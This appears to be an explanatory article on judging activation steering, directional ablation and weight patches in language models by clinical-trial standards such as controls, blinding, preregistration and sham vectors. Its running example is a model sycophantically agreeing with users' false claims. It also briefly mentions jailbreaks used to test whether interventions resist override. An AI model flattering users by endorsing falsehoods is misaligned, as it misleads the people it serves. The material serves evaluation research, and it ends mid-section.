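# Testing Internal Interventions on AI Models by the Standards of Clinical Trials

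## What are internal interventions, and what does a clinical trial test?

An internal intervention is a change to a language model's activations or weights, rather than its prompt, that is meant to change the model's behaviour. Researchers use such changes to make a model more truthful, switch the language it answers in, or correct a single wrong fact. A clinical trial is an experiment on people that measures the effects of a drug or other treatment, including harms. In both cases, nobody fully understands the system being treated, the outcome varies from case to case, and the person running the test usually hopes the treatment works. Medical researchers have developed safeguards against the resulting mistakes, but researchers who work on models often judge an internal intervention on a few dozen prompts they chose themselves.

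Suppose a chat model tends to agree with users who state something false, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A researcher builds a vector to stop this. What has the researcher built, and what would show that it works?

### Activations and weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer uses the vector there and information from earlier positions to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

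Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes its input, including those in the residual stream. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, worked with two small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has 16 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 1,600 residual-stream vectors, one for each layer and token position. Each vector contains 2,048 numbers. Anyone who wants to intervene has to choose which of these vectors to change.

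Weights are the numbers set by training. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the model computes new activations for each one. Steering and ablation act on activations and have no effect once switched off, whereas a fine-tuning patch lasts because it changes the weights.

### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength, or dose. The usual way to build v is to take two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, P with it and N without it, and subtract one average from the other:

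v = (mean of h over P) − (mean of h over N)

For the false-claims example, P could contain a hundred conversations in which the assistant corrects the user, and N the same hundred with the assistant agreeing. Averaging removes differences between conversations, such as topic, and keeps the difference between correcting and agreeing. Adding v to the activations in a new conversation then pushes them towards correcting, and a negative α pushes them towards agreeing.

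Steering has many variants. In the simplest, which the beginners' guide *Implementing activation steering* describes, v is the activation for the word "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) briefly surveys the common methods. Activation Addition uses one pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position as the model generates its answer. Inference-Time Intervention works on attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between positions, rather than on the whole residual stream. Where no matched pairs exist, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) mentions taking the average activation over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over the full dataset.

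*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) rescales every vector to length one, so that the strength α alone sets the size of the push. Without that step, a strength of 5 can be a very different dose in one study than in another.

The recipe's weak point is the contrast between P and N, which should ideally differ only in the target concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other things that tend to differ along with it: length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task. For example, replies that correct a user are probably longer than replies that agree, and contain more words like "actually" and "no". A vector built from these replies might encode contradiction in general and have little to do with truth.

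### Directional ablation

Ablation removes something from the model's computation. To remove a direction, one measures how far h extends along it and subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The vector d has length one, and the dot product h·d is a number that gives the position of h along d. In two dimensions, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2. Ablation subtracts 2d from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with d is zero. The part of h at right angles to d is unchanged. Steering along d with α = 3 would instead raise the dot product from 2 to 5. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while the shift in ablation depends on the activation's dot product with d.

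For example, to study output language, Srivastav collected activations for 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages, such as English and Chinese, and looked for the direction that best separated the languages. The search used principal component analysis, which finds the main axes along which data vary, rather than a difference of means. Adding that direction to an English conversation tests whether it is enough to make the model answer in Chinese, and removing it from a Chinese conversation tests whether the model needs it to keep answering in Chinese.

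Srivastav's ablation formula differs a little from the one above:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

where μ is the average activation at that layer. This version moves every activation to the average position along d, not to zero. The difference matters when typical activations sit far from zero, because zero is then a value the rest of the network rarely receives, and any damage that follows may come from the strangeness of the value and not from the loss of the information.

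### Fine-tuning patches

A fine-tuning patch is a small change to the weights that aims to correct one behaviour or fact. The researcher with the false-claims problem could drop the vector and train the model briefly on conversations in which the assistant corrects the user. Much of a model's weight sits in large matrices, and a popular way to keep the change small is a low-rank update:

W′ = W + BA

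Training keeps the existing matrix W frozen and adjusts only B, which is tall and thin, and A, which is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the rank) of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

Direct editing skips the training examples and computes the new weights with a formula. It treats a matrix inside the model as a store of facts: when a vector k that stands for a subject comes in ("the Eiffel Tower"), the vector Wk that comes out carries facts about it ("is in Paris"). To make the output t instead, one can set

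W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly t. For any other input, the output shifts in proportion to the input's overlap with k, so an input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. Practical editing methods refine the formula to disturb other outputs as little as possible, but the inputs for related subjects overlap, so an edit to one subject can also change the outputs for others.

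### What each part of a trial guards against

*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is a standard reference on trial design from ICH, the body that harmonises drug-testing rules across Europe, Japan and the United States. ICH expects every trial that supports a marketing application to have a protocol, a document that sets out the design and the main analysis before the trial begins. Most parts of a protocol are there to prevent a particular false conclusion, and each has a counterpart in the case of the vector.

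Suppose the model corrects the user in 34 of 40 conversations with the vector and in 33 of 40 without it. Without the second number, the researcher could mistake the first for an effect of the vector. In a trial, the control arm is the group that provides the second number. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) describes its purpose as separating the effects of the treatment from what would have happened anyway through the natural course of the disease, people's expectations or other treatment. Control patients may get a placebo, nothing, a different dose or an existing drug, and the choice determines what the trial can show. Comparing the vector with no vector shows whether it does anything. Comparing it with a sham, such as a random vector of the same size, shows whether its particular direction matters. Comparing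 it with an active comparator, such as a prompt that asks the model to correct errors, shows whether the vector was worth building.

Randomisation deals with a subtler error. If doctors decide who gets the drug, they may give it to the healthier patients, which makes the drug look more effective than it is. Assigning patients by chance tends to even out the groups, including on traits that nobody thought to measure. The researcher would make the doctors' mistake by testing the vector on crude falsehoods (the Earth is flat) and the plain model on subtle ones. The vector would then seem to produce corrections that the model would have made without it.

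Blinding keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. FDA warns that patients may feel better because they expect to, that observers may be quicker to notice a good outcome in a treated patient, and that knowledge of the treatment may sway decisions about whose results to include. If a model replies, "That's a popular idea, though not everyone agrees," it's unclear whether that is a correction, and a researcher who knows that the vector was on has a reason to count it as one. So does a judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs, if its instructions mention the vector. Hiding the labels keeps more generous marking from being mistaken for better replies. Blinding can still fail. ICH notes that a treatment's visible effects may give it away, and a strong vector can make text odd enough for a judge to guess that the vector was on.

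An endpoint is an outcome by which a trial judges success, and the primary endpoint is the one that the protocol names in advance as decisive. ICH generally recommends a single primary endpoint and regards changing it after seeing who received what as almost always unacceptable. Suppose a researcher tracks ten unrelated measures (corrections, apologies, hedges, the probability of the word "no" and so on) and the vector affects none of them. If each has a 5 per cent chance of showing an effect by luck, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will, giving the researcher a false success to report. Picking the best of many settings carries the same risk. Sixteen layers and ten strengths make 160 combinations, and the one that scores best on a given set of prompts does so partly by luck. To avoid this, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, position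 and strength before evaluating any test item. ICH likewise distinguishes exploratory trials, whose hypotheses may come from the data, from confirmatory trials, which test hypotheses stated beforehand and are the only kind of the two that can prove a drug works.

Testing a single dose can mislead. If α is too small, the model keeps agreeing, and the researcher may wrongly discard a useful vector. The model produces gibberish when α is too large, and a careless researcher could count that as a success because the output no longer contains agreement. Dose-finding studies test several doses to learn how the response changes with dose, what starting dose is sensible, and when a higher dose brings no further benefit.

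Finally, a clinical trial records harms. ICH's 2025 guideline on good clinical practice defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant who received the product, whether or not the product caused it. Investigators record the event before judging its cause, because if they recorded only what the drug plausibly did, they would miss side effects that nobody foresaw. Applying this standard to the vector means running it on true claims, arithmetic, recipe requests and anything else users send, and recording everything that gets worse. If researchers test it only on false claims, a model that contradicts every user gets a perfect score, and they wrongly conclude that the vector has made it truthful.

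### The four phases

Drug developers run these tests in a sequence of studies. The participant numbers below come from FDA's *Step 3*, an introduction for the general public. The last column shows how the idea applies to the vector.

| Phase | Participants | Main aim | For the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find how much the body tolerates, and the acute side effects | Find the strengths at which output stays coherent |
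| II | Up to several hundred patients | Look for early signs of benefit, gather more safety data | See whether corrections rise, then settle layer, strength and endpoint |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Show whether the benefit is real, find less common side effects | Test the settled version on many new prompts, against controls |
| IV | Several thousand patients, after approval | Watch safety in ordinary use | Monitor the deployed model |

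According to the FDA, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase I, 33 per cent from phase II and 25 to 30 per cent from phase III. Multiplying these rates gives 6 or 7 drugs that pass all three phases for every 100 that start. Later phases also enrol more people, which helps reveal rare side effects. A side effect that affects one person in a thousand has about a 4 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 40 people, and a 95 per cent chance among 3,000.

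The phases don't have to follow a fixed order. In its 2022 guidance on clinical studies, FDA calls the phase concept "a description and not a requirement", and phases may overlap or merge. The difference in purpose between phases carries over to models. A test on a few dozen prompts that the vector's builder picked and looked at while tuning it is an exploratory study, however large the effect.

### One prompt, run twice

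A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it at the same time, so trials compare groups of different people or use a crossover design, in which each patient gets both treatments in random order. ICH's main concern about crossover trials is carryover, when the first treatment still has an effect while the patient is on the second. It wants crossover trials used only for chronic, stable diseases, with a washout period between treatments long enough for the first drug's effects to wear off completely.

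This problem does not arise with a model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that the input and the intervention together fully determine a network's activations and output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which a tiny network receives the input [0, 1] and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". When the network runs again on the same input, with one internal value forced from −0.34 to 1.34, it outputs 0.48, which counts as "true". Nothing else changed, so the forced value accounts for the whole difference.

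The researcher can run every conversation in the test set twice, once with the vector and once without. The results can still vary by chance if a chat model samples its next token at random, but the researcher can always take the most likely token instead or repeat the sampling many times. Nothing carries over from one run to the next. To run the model without a fine-tuning patch, the researcher only needs a copy of the old weights.

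Because both arms contain the same prompts, researchers don't need to randomise prompts between them, and it is much easier to attribute a difference to the intervention. The comparison does not establish whether the chosen prompts resemble what users will send, whether the chosen layer and strength work beyond the prompts used to select them, or how the intervention affects unmeasured behaviour.

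## Do internal fixes beat a simple prompt?

In direct comparisons, a written instruction tends to work at least as well as a steering vector meant to produce the same behaviour. The gap has narrowed since 2025, and some trained interventions now outperform instructions. The usual test of a vector leaves out the instruction, so it can't show which works better.

### The usual test

Researchers usually test the vector against false claims with multiple-choice questions in which option A agrees with the user and option B corrects them. They measure how much the vector raises the probability of B at several layers and strengths, report the best result, and compare it with the same model without the vector.

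All of this makes success easier. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering does well in constrained settings such as multiple-choice benchmarks, but more thorough evaluations expose notable limitations. Searching for the vector's best strength also gives it an advantage the alternatives may not get. That search takes hundreds of sampled responses per vector because the right strength differs from one vector to the next, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*.

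In an early critique, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) set four requirements for evaluating steering. The first is to test the model on open-ended output. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat with a vector meant to make it corrigible (willing to let people change it). When asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone, the steered model chose "yes" from lettered yes and no options. Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The second result matters more because people rarely give a chat model lettered options.

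Their second requirement is to look at probabilities as well as text, because a single sampled answer may not show a vector's effect. A model steered with a vector for short-sightedness was offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and wrote that it would prefer "the latter". The vector seemed to have failed, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at that point, so the model could easily have written "immediate" if sampled again. Without the vector, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

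Third, the measure should allow comparison between behaviours. Counting words like "bride" and "groom" works for a vector that promotes talk of weddings, but there is no similar list of words for honesty. Fourth, the test needs a baseline, which for Pres and colleagues is the unmodified model, because that model may already behave as desired.

Their own test uses 50 open-ended prompts, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and measures how the intervention changes the log-likelihood of each. Measuring the two changes separately shows whether an intervention promotes a behaviour, suppresses its opposite, or both. Among the continuations where the model's initial preference was weakest, Inference-Time Intervention raised truthful ones by 0.08 and lowered untruthful ones by 0.08. The short-sightedness vector lowered far-sighted continuations by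 0.05 but also lowered short-sighted ones by 0.02, so a single score for the difference would have made it look like a modest success.

### The prompt as an active comparator

The baseline that Pres and colleagues ask for corresponds to an untreated group in a clinical trial. An active comparator, the existing treatment, is harder to beat. For a model, the existing treatment is a sentence in the prompt. It takes a minute to write, anyone can read it, and it works even when the user cannot access the model's activations.

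A trial that compares a new treatment with an existing one, called an active comparator, can aim to show superiority or non-inferiority. Let D be the new treatment's success rate minus the old one's. The trial shows superiority if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for D lies above zero. It shows non-inferiority if the whole interval lies above −M, where M is the largest loss that doctors would accept, fixed in advance. A non-inferior treatment can still be worth having if it is cheaper, safer or easier to take.

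Suppose a prompt produces corrections in 80 of 100 conversations and the vector in 78 of another 100. D is −2 percentage points, with an interval from about −13 to +9. If M is 5 points, the test shows neither superiority nor non-inferiority, so it doesn't support the claim that the vector "matches" the prompt. With 2,000 conversations in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about −4.5 to +0.5. The vector is then non-inferior, because the whole interval is above −5.

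Non-inferiority also requires that the old treatment worked in this trial, because two useless treatments look equally good. The comparison must also be fair. Testing an internal fix against a badly written prompt is like testing a new drug against half the usual dose of the old one, and we learn little from either.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares internal interventions with prompting on a large scale. The model must answer an ordinary instruction while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. The benchmark samples 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

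For each concept, the model answers ten instructions. Each steering method is tried at 14 strengths. The best strength is chosen on five of the instructions and scored on the other five, which removes most of the luck from the choice. A language model writes the steering prompt for each concept. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the instruction gets an overall score of zero.

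| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts, 2B only) | 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (low-rank change to weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
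| Sparse-autoencoder direction | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Difference of means, the standard method for making a steering vector, scored about a quarter as high as the prompt. Fine-tuning scored nearly as high as the prompt on the small model but well below it on the larger one, where the prompt's score rose by almost half.

The task does suit prompts, since "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction to follow. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their concept labels lean towards particular words and miss higher-level abstractions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by making the same target progressively more specific. In its personality tests, the broadest target was to express a trait such as autonomy, and the narrowest was to use a particular word, such as "self-authored". On Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means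 vector scored 3.10 out of 4 at the broadest level, against 2.99 for an instruction. At the narrowest level, the vector scored 0.05 and the instruction 3.17. The other two models showed the same pattern. The vector's small lead on broad traits also depended on a weak comparator. Adding three worked examples to the instruction erased the lead on Gemma and reversed it on the other two models.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found a similar divide across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. On a 100-point scale, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, which takes knowledge as well as manner, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Even the near-tie on personality looks doubtful, because the coherence of the text over all behaviours averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with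 prompting. In a clinical trial, such a loss of coherence would count as a serious side effect, so similar scores on the primary endpoint would not make the two methods equal.

Each of these studies used one to three models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36, from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods it tested, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace a prompt. A prompt with five examples (France–Paris, Japan–Tokyo and so on) gets a model to name capitals, and the vector should have the same effect without the examples. The five-example prompt is therefore the natural comparator.

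| Share of model–task pairs in which the vector reached… | Half the prompt's accuracy | 90 per cent of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, settings searched | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures show the vectors at their best, since they use the best layer for each model and task. The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final word probabilities with those from an earlier layer. The original study tested it only on the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain in that family, from 26 to 32 per cent on one measure of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Of nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

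### Steering that learns from prompts

Steering researchers responded to these results by training better vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a vector on pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the first reply more likely than the second, and removing its direction should make the second more likely. At layer 20, a single vector scores 0.606 on the smaller AxBench model and 0.892 on the larger, which closes most of the gap to the prompt.

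Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), who list these scores in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further and copied the prompt itself. They take a reply that shows the desired behaviour and run the model on it twice, with and without the steering prompt. The difference in activations at each token is what the prompt did there. It turned out to be large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method therefore lets the activation set its own dose:

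h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training finds the direction v, along with w and b, which determine how strongly to push at each token. The strongest version of the method does this at every layer and learns to reproduce the activations the prompt causes.

On AxBench, this version scored 0.871 on the small model and 1.120 on the large one, against 0.731 and 1.075 for the prompt. The lead on the large model is small, and Heyman and Vandeputte took the prompt's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it. The training replies on AxBench also came from a stronger language model, so the intervention had good examples to learn from while the prompted model had only an instruction. On three personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte set the strength so that steered text was as coherent as prompted text. Their method then beat the prompt on all three models tested, by about 1 point out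 of 100 on two and by 12 on the third. Under the same condition, an ordinary difference-of-means vector scored between 29 and 35, compared with 72 to 96 for prompts. On formatting instructions, such as writing a set number of sections, the new method mostly scored lower than the prompt.

An October 2026 comparison gives steering a more impressive record. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the difference between one concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, then keep only the part that lies along directions where the target varies more than the others do. Their results on Gemma-2-9B were:

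| Benchmark | Unmodified | Prompt | Their vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Truthfulness (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Personality (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |

The vector beats the prompt three times out of four, but the comparison was uneven. Xenos and colleagues tuned the vector's settings separately for each concept, while the prompt was one short instruction to incorporate the concept throughout. On truthfulness, the model did worse with that instruction than with none. These results therefore don't show that the vector would beat a good prompt.

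The newest head-to-head comparison has a better design. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (November 2026) gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters six occupational roles, such as mergers lawyer and cashier. They compared five arms: no intervention, a role prompt, a role vector, both together, and a random vector of the same size. They chose the vector's strength on separate questions, using a rule fixed beforehand. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and fully in role.

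On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector raised the success rate from 9.3 to 32.0 per cent, which was 2.6 points below the prompt and not a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that the vector is non-inferior, because five-sixths of the questions lay outside the role's field, where neither method did well. On questions inside the field, the vector succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time and the prompt 80.0 per cent, a gap few people would accept as a non-inferiority margin. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector trailed the prompt by about 20 points overall. Steering also did not clearly make the role last longer over 30-turn conversations.

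### When the prompt isn't enough

A drug that works less well than the standard treatment on average can still help patients who don't respond to the standard one. Some researchers make the same argument for steering, which they want to use when a model doesn't follow its instructions or a user persuades it to abandon them.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared prompting with steering on four models and five tasks. Prompts did well at setting sentiment and politeness and at getting models to put the final answer to a maths problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control on safety and when the answer had to appear in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models box their answers by default, so an instruction to box the answer is easier to follow than an instruction to write it in plain text.

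Wu, Yu and colleagues used jailbreaks, messages written to get around a model's restrictions, to try to override fixes meant to keep a concept out of the model's answers. Their trained interventions resisted jailbreaks that defeated a prompt with the same aim. But a prompt can also override an internal intervention. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors shifted how extroverted a model's choices were on a questionnaire, but they had no observable effect at any strength when the system prompt described the model as an extrovert.

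A claim about failed prompts has to be tested on conversations where the prompt failed. Both the prompt and the vector need a fresh run on those conversations, because if the model samples its words at random, the prompt would succeed on some of them at a second attempt.

Steering can also supplement a prompt. The equivalent clinical design is an add-on trial, in which everyone gets the standard treatment and only one group also gets the new one. The evidence for this use of steering is more favourable. Adding one of Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer interventions to the prompt raised compliance with formatting instructions from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent on Gemma-2-9B. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found gains of 5 to 8 points from adding a weak role vector to a role prompt, wherever the text stayed coherent enough. Both teams also saw some loss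 of coherence, with the coherence score on Mistral falling from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

### Usefulness and explanation

Comparing a vector with a prompt measures the vector's practical value but doesn't explain why it works. The vector against false claims could outscore every prompt because it makes the model contradict everyone, and a vector that loses to a prompt may still encode exactly what its builder thinks it does. In the role experiment on Qwen, the role vector did much worse than the prompt within the role's own field, but it raised the overall success rate by 22.8 points. A random vector produced no detectable gain, so the role vector's direction mattered.

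Similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely steered activations resembled those that a prompt produces. When they added a vector at a single layer, the activations at that layer were less like the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. The resemblance appeared only in later layers.

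## What is a fair sham for a steering vector?

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept it is named after. Any vector of the same size might have the same effect. Surgery has a similar problem, since a patient might improve because of the anaesthesia, the incision, the rest or the hope of getting better. A sham operation keeps all of these and leaves out the step that is supposed to help.

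*A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley et al., 2002) tested a common operation in which surgeons work through small cuts to rinse an arthritic knee or clean up its damaged surfaces. In earlier studies without a control group, about half the patients reported less pain afterwards. Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients to a rinse, a clean-up or a sham, in which the surgeon cut the skin and acted out the operation but put no instruments into the joint. Two years later, average pain on a 100-point scale was 53.7 after the rinse, 51.4 after the clean-up and 51.6 after the sham.

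Trials of stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, had less clear results. In the ORBITA trial (2017), Al-Lamee and colleagues gave 200 patients with stable angina, or chest pain on exertion, either a stent or a sham procedure after six weeks of adjusting their drugs. Six weeks later, the stent group could exercise for 28.4 seconds longer than before and the sham group for 11.8 seconds longer. The difference of 16.6 seconds had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8.9 to 42.0, which left open whether stents help. In ORBITA-2 (2023), Rajkumar and colleagues took 301 patients off their angina drugs first. The stent group exercised 59.5 seconds longer than the sham group, with an interval from 16.0 to 103.0, and had less angina. A likely explanation is that the drugs in the first trial had left little angina for the stents to relieve.

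Deciding what a sham should keep is harder for a steering vector than for surgery. A surgeon knows which step is supposed to help, but a steering vector's effect could come from its length, from where it lies among the model's usual activations, from the texts used to compute it, or from the method of computing it.

### Five kinds of sham

| Sham | What it shares with the real vector | Rival explanation it tests |
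|---|---|---|
| Random vector, equal length | Length | Any push this long would do it |
| Random vector, equal off-target KL | Amount of disturbance to unrelated text | The real vector is just a stronger dose |
| Random vector in the main subspace | Lies where activations vary most | Any push along the model's busiest directions would do it |
| Shuffled labels | Texts and recipe | The texts or the recipe produce the effect, whatever the labels |
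| Unrelated contrast | Recipe, and a coherent meaning | Any difference between two meaningful sentences would do it |

A random vector is a weak sham. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a random vector in d dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 0.014 in the 5,120 dimensions of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. Most of a random vector also lies outside the few directions along which the model's activations vary most, and it may fail to steer the model for that reason alone. Drawing the vector from the subspace those directions span, called the main activation subspace, removes this problem.

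Shuffled labels keep more of the original. For each pair of a correcting and an agreeing reply, the researcher flips a coin and reverses the difference on tails, then averages the differences as usual:

v_shuf = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and εᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen by coin flip. The shuffled vector is built from the same texts by the same method, but its labels are random. Shuffling can't rule out a confound present in every pair. If the correcting replies are always longer, for example, the coin flips scramble length and correction together. If the real vector outperforms the shuffled ones, that shows the labels matter, but not that the vector is about correcting people.

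An unrelated contrast is a vector built in the normal way from sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Unlike a shuffled vector, it has a coherent meaning. Its weakness is that a person decides what counts as unrelated, and the model may connect trains to the target behaviour in a way nobody expects.

### Equal length is not equal dose

Most researchers who use a random vector give it the same length as the real one. Length is a poor guide to how much a vector disturbs the model. Take a prompt that has nothing to do with the target behaviour. Let p(y) be the probability of next token y, and let p_c(y) be its probability after adding cv, where v has length one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the probabilities have moved:

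KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_c(y)]

KL is zero when c = 0 and can never be negative, so its slope at c = 0 must also be zero. That removes the linear term, and for small c the quadratic term dominates:

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the tokens' log-probabilities change as the activation moves along v. This value can differ greatly from one direction to another.

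Suppose vᵀFv is 0.04 for the real vector and 0.0004 for a random one. At length 5, the real vector produces a KL of 0.5 and the random one 0.005. The sham is a hundred times weaker by this measure, so its failure to change behaviour means very little. To give both a KL of 0.1, the researcher needs a length of about 2.2 for the real vector and 22 for the random one.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match their vectors in this way. They measure off-target KL, the average KL over a set of unrelated prompts, and adjust the strength of every vector, real or sham, until it falls between 0.09 and 0.11. The search for each strength uses only the unrelated prompts, so nobody can tune the real vector to succeed or the sham to fail. Once all the vectors have the same KL, call it κ, the change in a behaviour score s is roughly:

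Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

where g is the direction in which s rises fastest. Vectors with equal κ differ in effect because some line up with g better than others do for the same amount of disturbance, and that is what a claim about direction should be about.

The match holds only for the prompts used to make it. Two vectors can disturb the model equally on recipe requests but by different amounts in conversations about false claims.

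### Ranking the real vector

One random vector may happen to be unusually weak or strong, so a fair test needs many. Suppose the researcher makes B shams and the real vector is nothing special, just one more draw from the same population. Then it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 vectors, and its chance of coming first is 1/(B + 1). The rank p-value follows from this:

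p = (1 + number of shams that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With five random vectors as shams, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, however badly all five do. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 shams, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Running the same five vectors on ten thousand more prompts doesn't lower this limit, because it gives a more precise estimate of what those five do but no more information about what a sixth would do.

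Using several kinds of sham further raises the number of shams needed. The Holm correction, which guards against lucky results when there are several tests, multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3. Luo and colleagues began with 100 shams of each kind and a threshold of 0.01. The smallest possible corrected p-value was then 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have passed. They increased the number to 320 of each kind, which lowers the minimum to 3/321, or about 0.0093.

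### What the shams did on Qwen3-14B

The main vector Luo and colleagues tested resembles the one in the running example and is meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They applied it at layer 28 on 128 test items and measured the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two possible answers. The real vector moved this gap by 4.23 on average, which multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 69. They then ran 960 shams at matched KL.

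| Sham (320 of each) | Effect that 5% of shams exceed | Shams that matched the real vector | Adjusted p | Shams with cosine to the real vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random in main subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The real vector beat every random vector and every vector from the main subspace. Its comparison with the shuffled vectors missed the preset significance threshold of 0.01 but would have passed at the more usual 0.05.

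The random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, which is 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect and enough to triple the odds of the desired answer. A random vector and its exact opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so if reversing a vector simply reversed its effect, the effects would cancel out on average. The average was well above zero, which suggests that disturbing this model tends to make it less agreeable whichever direction the vector points.

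The real vector's effect depends heavily on which way it points. It moved the score by 4.23, and reversing it moved the score by −3.90, almost a mirror image. If a fixed quarter of the effect came from disturbance alone, the reversed vector should have kept that quarter. Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23, as one might subtract a placebo response, therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

This still doesn't make the direction unique. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 shams by their cosine with the real vector, those near 0.3 had 73 per cent of its effect and those near 0.5 had 85 per cent. A vector could point mostly in a different direction and still have a much larger effect than a set of random vectors. These groups mix different kinds of sham and come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

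### Why shuffled vectors resemble the real one

All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities with it between 0.80 and 0.93, so they pointed in largely the same direction.

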